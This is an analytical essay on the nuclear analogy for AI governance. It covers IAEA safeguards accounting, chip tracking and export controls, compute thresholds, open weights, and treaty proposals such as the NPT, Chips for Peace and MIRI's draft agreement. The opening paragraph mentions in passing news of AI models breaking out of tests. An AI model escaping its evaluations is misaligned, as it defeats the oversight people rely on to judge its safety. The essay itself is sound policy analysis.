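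Hatz's review covers scholars' arguments and contains no evidence on whether nuclear language changes what the public thinks. Speeches can't show this either, because people who heard Pritzker in September 2026 were also hearing about models breaking out of tests and a researcher resigning with a warning of extinction. A survey experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would describe the same policy to randomly chosen groups, using a nuclear comparison for one group, a comparison with electricity for another and no comparison for a third, and then measure support. Claims that nuclear language frightens people into regulation, or into a race, need evidence of this kind.

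### What scholars use nuclear history for

Hatz found the 43 works by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" or "IAEA", and added others from the reference lists. A work qualified if it was mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations for AI. These rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but they exclude a writer who examines the analogy, rejects it and recommends nothing. So the 43 works probably lean towards people who found nuclear history useful, and their number is weak evidence of how scholars in general regard the analogy.

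Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **The early development of a powerful technology.** These studies cover the years from the discovery of fission to the failure of the first plans for control. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance.
- **International security and strategy.** This group uses ideas from the Cold War, such as deterrence, to study rivalry over AI, mainly between the United States and China.
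- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the favourite model here, although most of the analyses also stress how badly it fits.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** These works look at the NRC and at regulators in fields such as aviation and medicine. Some also study nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits what the operator must pay and requires insurance.

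Hatz finds the work on domestic regulation quite optimistic, in contrast to the doubts about an IAEA for AI. One likely reason is that a government can regulate companies within its borders without first persuading a rival state. As AI has advanced, the literature has shifted its focus from the 1940s towards later institutions such as the IAEA and the NPT, and Hatz warns that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

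Hatz argues that scholars use nuclear history in several ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. This answers critics' usual objection that the two are too different for one to guide policy on the other. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues used that idea as a starting point for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed situation in which states deter each other from rushing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Nuclear history also supplies warnings, such as Boudreaux's that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. Finally, nuclear history widens what people are willing to consider. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which the Baruch Plan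 drew, proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. A proposal for an international monopoly over AI chips sounds less absurd because serious officials once considered the 1946 plan.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is worthless because the technologies differ, but it gives much less support to the politicians' use of the comparison. When Ratcliffe spoke of digital nuclear weapons, he was arguing that the models are dangerous enough to justify control, rather than borrowing a concept or a warning. That argument depends on a real likeness between the models and nuclear weapons.

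The scholarly uses have weaknesses too. Applying deterrence to AI brings in the assumption that each side can see roughly what the other is doing. Warnings from the Baruch Plan rest on one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and we can't know whether better terms would have saved the plan or the Cold War would have made any plan fail. Using nuclear history to imagine more ambitious policies doesn't necessarily lead to caution either. The commission that recommended a crash programme in 2024 also drew on a nuclear precedent.

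### Does the comparison flatter the nuclear record?

Another criticism would hold even if AI closely resembled nuclear technology. Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, argue that people who use nuclear governance as a model for AI credit it with successes that are open to dispute. They make this argument in the September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika retold in Russian.

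In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine do, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. LaRoche and Panda doubt that treaties and inspectors deserve most of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes after the United States offered protection and access to its markets and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies and turned towards regional cooperation. South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to get the bomb anyway. China and France, two of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, did not join it until 1992.

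LaRoche and Panda argue that luck played a large part in avoiding war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Pritzker's essay gives the kind of account LaRoche and Panda object to, in which dialogue, negotiation and a shared fear of destruction brought the superpowers back from the brink of war.

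Their claim that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme is one of the weaker parts of their case, because Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Iraq was still trying to build a bomb ten years later. Force therefore seems less effective than they suggest, which also weakens the idea that coercion achieved what is credited to the treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues instead that there are few nuclear states because the great majority of countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. The treaty may still have influenced that choice, since a country has less reason to build a weapon if inspectors can show that its neighbour is not building one.

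Asterisk's explanation is more troubling for AI than LaRoche and Panda's. Most governments could do without nuclear weapons because the weapons were expensive and had no other use. Few will decide they can do without a general-purpose technology. A treaty modelled on the NPT would then have to persuade countries to give up something they want, and Washington would need inducements at least as strong as those it offered South Korea. Rinaldi concludes that non-proliferation is a poor template for AI unless the United States is prepared to go to war over access to frontier models.

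The nuclear danger has not ended either. Rinaldi notes that the agreements that reduced the Cold War arsenals have since collapsed and that China has tripled its stockpile this decade. A Rim Country Gazette column, *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026), also criticizes Khanna's treaty for treating the nuclear threat as a closed chapter while Russia threatens to use such weapons in Ukraine. Arms control can decay, but it may still have been useful while it lasted. Rinaldi accepts that more states would have the bomb if Washington had not made non-proliferation a priority.

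In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, though they do not want governments to ignore nuclear history. In November 2026, Pritzker asked the incoming Congress for federal requirements on AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring (CBS News, *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). These demands fit LaRoche and Panda's priorities better than the treaty he had proposed at the start of his essay. The main federal instrument at the time was a voluntary accord in which the companies agreed to regulate themselves.

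## Controlling AI chips the way uranium and plutonium are controlled

Control of materials is the most concrete of the nuclear policies that people want to copy for AI. A bomb needs fissile material and a frontier model needs specialised chips, so a government that tracked the chips might know who could build such a model, and might be able to stop some of them. The nuclear system it would copy relies more on keeping records of material than on physically guarding it.

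### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A state under full safeguards must first declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition), the full procedures start once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they do not cover ore in a mine. The state also sends the agency the design of each plant, which the agency uses to divide the plant into areas with separate accounts.

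In each area the operator measures the stock, records everything that enters and leaves, and some months later measures again. The gap between the stock that the books predict and the stock that the operator finds is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the stock at the end. If an area starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 35, it should end with 105. If the operator then measures 104.6, the MUF is 0.4 kilograms.

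The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, where staff only have to count the assemblies. It is rarely zero in a plant that processes powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error, which can conceal a theft. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium.

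That is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), the amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and for less enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms. The figures allow for losses in manufacture. An analysis from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American think tank, calls the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium indefensible and would cut them by a factor of about eight, to 1 kilogram for plutonium.

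Inspectors use these quantities to decide how closely to look. They base how often they look on the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which the glossary puts at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. So a state that already had the metal and everything else ready could finish the parts within the agency's one-month goal.

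Inspectors measure nuclear material by weighing containers, analysing samples in a laboratory and reading the radiation it gives off. Between visits the IAEA relies on cameras and seals. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs every opening. A broken seal does not prove theft, but inspectors measure the material again when they find one. Inspectors also compare the books with the stock and match one site's shipments against another's receipts. Some visits come at short notice, since operators could otherwise borrow material from another site for the day or replace real fuel with dummies. The agency carried out more than 3,000 checks in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

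These measures apply to declared material. In the 1990s the agency strengthened the system after discovering that some states under full safeguards had material at sites they had never declared. Inspectors now also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces that can reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

### Counting chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made what has become the standard case for governing AI through compute. Chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are information that people can copy and pass on. A large cluster of chips is easy to notice because it fills a data centre and draws a lot of power. An owner can keep other people from using a chip, officials can measure how much computing it does, and very few companies make the best ones.

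Their comparison with uranium is more careful than the usual slogan. It likens chips to centrifuges rather than to uranium, because chips process data as centrifuges process uranium. Data centres are then the enrichment plants, and trained models are the enriched uranium.

Accounting for AI chips could start at the factory. TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. By contrast, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinates nuclear export controls. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register that would use a unique number to follow each chip from the factory to its final data centre. The register could leave out the chips in phones, cars and laptops, because data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced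 in 2022.

In some ways chips would be easier to account for than plutonium. Staff can count them, so the unaccounted-for figure should be zero, and nobody can steal 1 per cent of a chip. Small losses also matter less. Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium might make a bomb, but a few hundred stolen chips would not train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands.

Undeclared chips are harder to detect. They give off no radiation, so port detectors cannot find them, and surface swabs would not show whether a room once held them. Inspectors would have to look for large buildings and large electricity bills. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This requirement would be a modest version of a nuclear declaration.

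The biggest problem with controlling AI chips this way is that they have many ordinary uses. An inspector who finds 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in an undeclared workshop needs no further explanation. Ten thousand AI chips might be training a dangerous model, but they might also be recommending videos or answering customers' questions, and makers sell millions of chips for these purposes. An inspector therefore learns much less from locating chips than from locating uranium.

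### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has relied on export licences instead of a register. It first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2026, after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips there, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licence conditions. It capped sales of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

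Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power in Southeast Asia and sending their work there over the internet. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects such remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A model trained in Malaysia can be sent to Beijing as a file, whereas a state that paid a foreign plant to enrich its uranium would still have to ship the product home across a border that others might be watching.

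On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule to close this gap. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises it. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. If a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it serves such companies. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that file reports. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which pick what shoppers and social media users see next. This exemption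 shows how hard it is to write a chip rule without restricting ordinary business.

The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in American export rules. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. It is the closest equivalent in chip control to a significant quantity, though BIS chose the number rather than deriving it from physics.

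The rule followed a smuggling case. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and once one of Nvidia's larger customers, of moving advanced chips into China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials that June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. According to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, only in November 2026, although four departments had wanted it there for months.

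This was extremely slow by the standards of nuclear safeguards, which set a one-month detection goal for the most dangerous uranium. Better detection would not have helped much, because officials already had suspicions but were slow to act on them.

Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many chips are smuggled. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list*. Nvidia calls the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, but Nvidia is hardly a neutral judge, and its claim covers only the diversion that the authorities and the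 press have found.

### Checking where a chip is and what it does

Congress may soon require some way of telling whether an exported chip has gone where it should not. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which would impose this requirement, and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. To comply, the seller could use inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a "ping", in which the chip signals its location when it connects to a network.

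A ping can use the speed of light to limit how far a chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. A chip moved from Singapore to Guangzhou, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret that the chip uses to produce its code. It also cannot locate a chip that stays offline, although a chip that stops answering is grounds for a visit, as a broken seal would be.

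The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed the remark or put anything in writing. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the ping to be the cheapest of the options it studied, according to Infobae.

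The proposed chip inspections are weaker than nuclear inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a March 2026 version of the bill required only "periodic" audits, so a smuggler could move chips back before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. The Act would also only locate chips, not switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would have to confirm that it had a licence before it connected, similar to the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

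None of these checks reveals what a chip is computing. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (single calculations), and told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who rented enough computing for such a run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports also need checking. An inspector could require the operator to account for all computing time, which for 10,000 chips is 240,000 chip-hours a day. But a dishonest operator could label a forbidden run as something harmless, and an inspector who examined the work would learn commercial or military secrets.

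Arms control has faced this problem with warheads, and engineers developed "information barriers" that confirm a warhead meets agreed conditions without revealing its design. Sastry and colleagues hope chips could likewise produce a single yes-or-no answer about whether a computation followed the rules. They also describe a scheme in which several parties would have to consent before a risky run could start. They present both ideas as sketches that still need research.

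### A threshold that weakens every year

Even perfect reporting would run into improving algorithms. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes C₀ operations today, and that better methods divide the requirement by a factor g each year. After t years the requirement is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Suppose the computing that an ability requires is C₀ today and falls by a factor of g each year. If a government fixes its reporting threshold at C₀, after t years the threshold catches only runs that use at least g^t times the computing the ability then requires. With g = 3, the factor after three years is 27. This value of g is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With g = 2 the factor after three years is 8, and with g = 5 it is 125.

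Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing to reach Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million in early 2024. But they calculated that figure for a run a fifth as large, and their own assumptions about the chip's speed, idle time and rent give about $520 million for the full 10^26. If g = 3, the same ability would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years and cost about $19 million at unchanged prices. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

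The November rule's limit seems strict now but would become less effective with progress. On the same assumptions about speed and idle time, 750 H100 chips would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations. After three years of progress at g = 3, they could produce an equally capable model in a little over six months.

Critics may think that the IAEA set its significant quantity for plutonium eight times too high, but the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not fall by two-thirds every year. Because thresholds for AI go out of date much faster, Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review them at least annually. Each time regulators lower a threshold, the rule covers more universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses, until it reaches the people it was supposed to leave alone.

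A fixed threshold still catches the biggest training runs, where new abilities tend to appear first, but it does not keep old abilities scarce.

### Open weights and the defenders' reply

Publishing a model's weights spreads existing abilities even faster, because anyone who downloads them skips the expensive training. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear history has no obvious parallel to this. Running a few copies of a model takes far less computing than training it, and they accept that compute controls cannot reliably cover the hardware needed to do so.

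Horowitz and Kahn, the critics in AI Frontiers, base their main objection on this. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military uses, states have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and there is no small group of companies left to control. They also expect Chinese firms to learn to make the chips eventually, since a ban gives them a strong reason to try.

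American policy on model weights is unsettled. The November rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on weights, which officials had never enforced. Yet in June 2026 the government had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to two closed models. Singh says officials have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban might keep American companies from using them, but it would not remove the copies that people elsewhere had already downloaded.

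Defenders of compute control answer that they never promised permanent scarcity. Sastry and colleagues argue that controls mostly affect when an ability spreads, and that society should use the delay, and the computing power it can still govern, to prepare defences. They would apply controls only to industrial-scale computing and only to harms too large to compensate afterwards. They see open weights as a reason to act early and protect weights from theft. Controls also limit how widely a model can be deployed, since a few copies may run on modest hardware but wide deployment takes thousands of specialised chips.

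They also acknowledge that controls can invade privacy, concentrate power in whoever allocates the chips, and push rivals to build a separate supply chain that outsiders cannot monitor. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, tries to soften the political objection. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely, and together withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Hatz notes that such clubs of advanced states risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots, a complaint many countries already make about the nuclear regime.

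The defenders' reply is strong if the delay is long enough to use. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, which is a rough guide to the delay for hacking. Tighter chip controls might lengthen it, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and need chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says several of these developers trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Half a year is enough time to fix many software weaknesses if the software's maintainers get early access to the closed model, but it is far too short to prepare a country for an engineered disease.

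## An international agency or treaty for AI on the nuclear model

Export controls are one government's policy, and the countries it targets have good reason to evade them. An international agreement would put rival countries under the same rules and make someone responsible for checking compliance. Governments first tried to write one for atomic energy in 1946, and most proposals for AI borrow either from that attempt or from the treaty that followed two decades later.

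### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who led the panel that wrote it. The panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants that nations owned and ran. The same plant can supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. The panel proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should control the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Nations could run only the safer activities, such as research with small reactors.

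This arrangement would have made cheating easy to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, a government that built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever reason it gave. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government could seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would notice, and other countries would have plants too.

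President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning and destroying atomic weapons and then working out the controls. Under Baruch's terms the United States would have kept the only bombs for an unspecified period while foreigners surveyed Soviet mines and factories. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy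 commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, and the Security Council never adopted it.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose 2021 study Hatz summarises, blame the loss of early support on Cold War tension and worries about sovereignty, as well as excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring at home. They infer that such periods of support are brief, so anyone who wants a similar agreement for AI would do well to have a draft ready before a crisis makes leaders willing to consider it.

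### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that it took about 25 years from the arrival of nuclear weapons to negotiate and bring in a workable global agreement. The NPT required much less than Baruch had proposed. Nations kept their own reactors and enrichment plants, the five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs, and the permanent members of the Security Council kept their vetoes.

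The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal. States without the bomb gave up the right to build one, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The assurance that their neighbours were also under inspection may have mattered more to the non-nuclear states than that promise. A state can leave with three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

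Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. They doubt that AI will get a similar agreement until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a gap like that, the leader is tempted to keep its lead and the follower still hopes to catch up. This is closer to the situation in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, than to 1968, when the treaty was signed.

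### What the IAEA may and may not do

Ordinary IAEA inspections under the NPT cover only declared material, and inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not obstruct them. The agency can request a special inspection at another location, but it cannot force the state to admit its inspectors.

The agency also has little power to punish. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the NPT specifies no penalties. The agency can cut off its own assistance, ask for material back and suspend a state's membership rights, but none of these would stop a government determined to have a bomb. Its main recourse is to report the state to the Security Council. It can do this without proving that material was diverted if it cannot confirm the state's compliance, a principle Baker describes as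 "guilty until verified innocent". In practice, the agency seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

Iraq exposed the biggest gap in these powers. While inspectors were visiting its declared sites in the 1980s, Iraq was working towards a bomb at secret ones, and the agency learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments pushed for stronger rules, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must also report its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its factories for equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, can take samples anywhere else in the country. The protocol is voluntary, and although over half of the NPT's non-nuclear states had adopted it when Baker wrote, many had not. The agency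 does not certify that those states have no secret sites.

Even with the protocol, the agency has no comprehensive way of its own to find secret sites. It relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker considers irreplaceable. An IAEA for AI would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way, and each government would have to trust an agency that acts on its rival's information.

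Inspectors in North Korea detected a problem, but their findings did not stop the country from building a bomb. Their measurements in 1992 indicated that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The next year it refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium work from 1994 until 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has made no practical difference.

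The agency's record on Iran is harder to judge. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's hidden enrichment plant in 2002, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors unusual access. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then began to enrich far beyond the limits. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a comment published by the London think tank Chatham House in June 2023, credited the agency with helping to restrain Iran "thus far". In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

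Baker finds that the strongest version of safeguards, with the Additional Protocol, had no known major failures. But North Korea never accepted the protocol and Iran applied it only for some years, so the states most likely to cheat have mostly stayed outside the strongest system. In both countries the agency warned of problems years before the crisis peaked, and the trouble was how other governments responded. A warning about a forbidden AI model might give governments only months to respond before the model was finished.

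### Proposals for AI

OpenAI's 2023 call for a body like the IAEA did not specify what a state would get for letting inspectors in, or what would happen to a state that refused. Later proposals include more of these terms. O'Keefe's 2024 plan, Chips for Peace, would give states access to chips in return for joining. The "NPT+" that Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed the same year would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for how its owners use it, and share the benefits. Hatz presents NPT+ as a way to rely less on highly intrusive monitoring.

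The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) specifies that inspectors from both countries would have to approve these runs on site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move to a monitored facility.

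Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An unmonitored owner running them without a break would reach the level that requires approval in about a week and the banned level in about two years. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Under the ban, nobody could lawfully train its equal from scratch in the same way, although people could keep using existing models.

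Improving algorithms would also weaken these thresholds. By Scher and colleagues' figures, algorithms have historically become three times as efficient each year. They would therefore also restrict research that makes training much more efficient, and would monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A democracy would find these measures the hardest part of the draft to accept. The draft cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated some nuclear ideas as secret from birth, but that law covered a much narrower subject than machine learning.

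The MIRI draft revives part of the Acheson-Lilienthal idea by treating any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to guess at a developer's intentions. Unlike Baruch's plan, it would allow vetoes, because an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The Council's duties include approving short-notice "challenge" inspections, so on a plain reading either country could block an inspection of itself. That may be the only arrangement the two would sign, but it leaves each relying on its own spies and, in the last resort, on the article that lets members take cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence.

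Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist yet. They accept these drawbacks because they consider racing more dangerous, so a reader who thinks superintelligence is distant or likely to be manageable has little reason to support the treaty.

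Any such treaty also needs terms for ending it and for withdrawing from it. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the agreement once it had served its purpose. This matters more for AI, because a permanent ban would give up far more than a permanent ban on bombs. Finke suggests a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. The fastest builder has taken about four months to complete a frontier data centre, so members could stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. MIRI would require twelve months' notice and let the coalition use that time to make sure the departing state could not pursue superintelligence. That might prevent another case like North Korea's,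 but it would make some governments more reluctant to join.

A more modest proposal came in September 2026, when 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, called for mandatory tests before release, shared incident reports and an international institution that could set standards and support verification, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). The signatories rejected a slowdown. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

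On 3 December the Oxford researcher Robert Trager proposed in *Foreign Affairs* a standards body that would judge whether governments regulate AI properly, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The new body would not send inspectors into companies. The task force began with a declaration at a G7 summit in 1989 and puts countries that perform poorly on grey and black lists, which leads banks to stop doing business with them. Trager thinks governments could set up the AI version within months and have members trade AI technology only with certified states.

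| Proposal | What states exchange | Who inspects | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All give up dangerous nuclear work; the United States gives up its bombs later | The international authority that runs the plants | The Security Council, without a veto |
| NPT, 1968 | No bomb, in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament | The IAEA | The Security Council, with vetoes |
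| OpenAI, 2023 | Not stated | A body like the IAEA | Not stated |
| Chips for Peace, 2024 | Safety rules at home, in return for chips and shared benefits | Each member's own regulators | Members, by withholding chips |
| NPT+, 2024 | Limits on who has advanced AI, in return for shared benefits | Less intrusive monitoring | Mostly norms of use |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Everyone stops short of superintelligence and keeps existing AI | A joint technical body, and American and Chinese intelligence | The two powers, through sanctions and, at the extreme, force |
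| Trager, 2026 | Agreed standards, in return for trade in AI | National regulators, whom the body assesses | Markets and trading partners |

Trager's plan looks the most achievable, but blacklisting works on countries that depend on the market more than the market depends on them, which is true of most countries but probably not of the United States or China.

### Whether anyone could verify it

Baker makes the best case that inspectors could check an AI treaty. He considers only rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, and asks whether each obstacle is worse than one that states have already overcome in nuclear arms control. The most obvious obstacle is secrecy, because states would have to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all states have already disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were.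 Baker roughly estimates that inspections would take about as much money and disruption as nuclear safeguards do, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, which is tiny compared with the budgets of AI companies.

Baker also answers the objection that no legal basis exists for such inspections. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew from weaker ones. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered whole countries, and Moscow and Washington inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can extend quickly when they want to.

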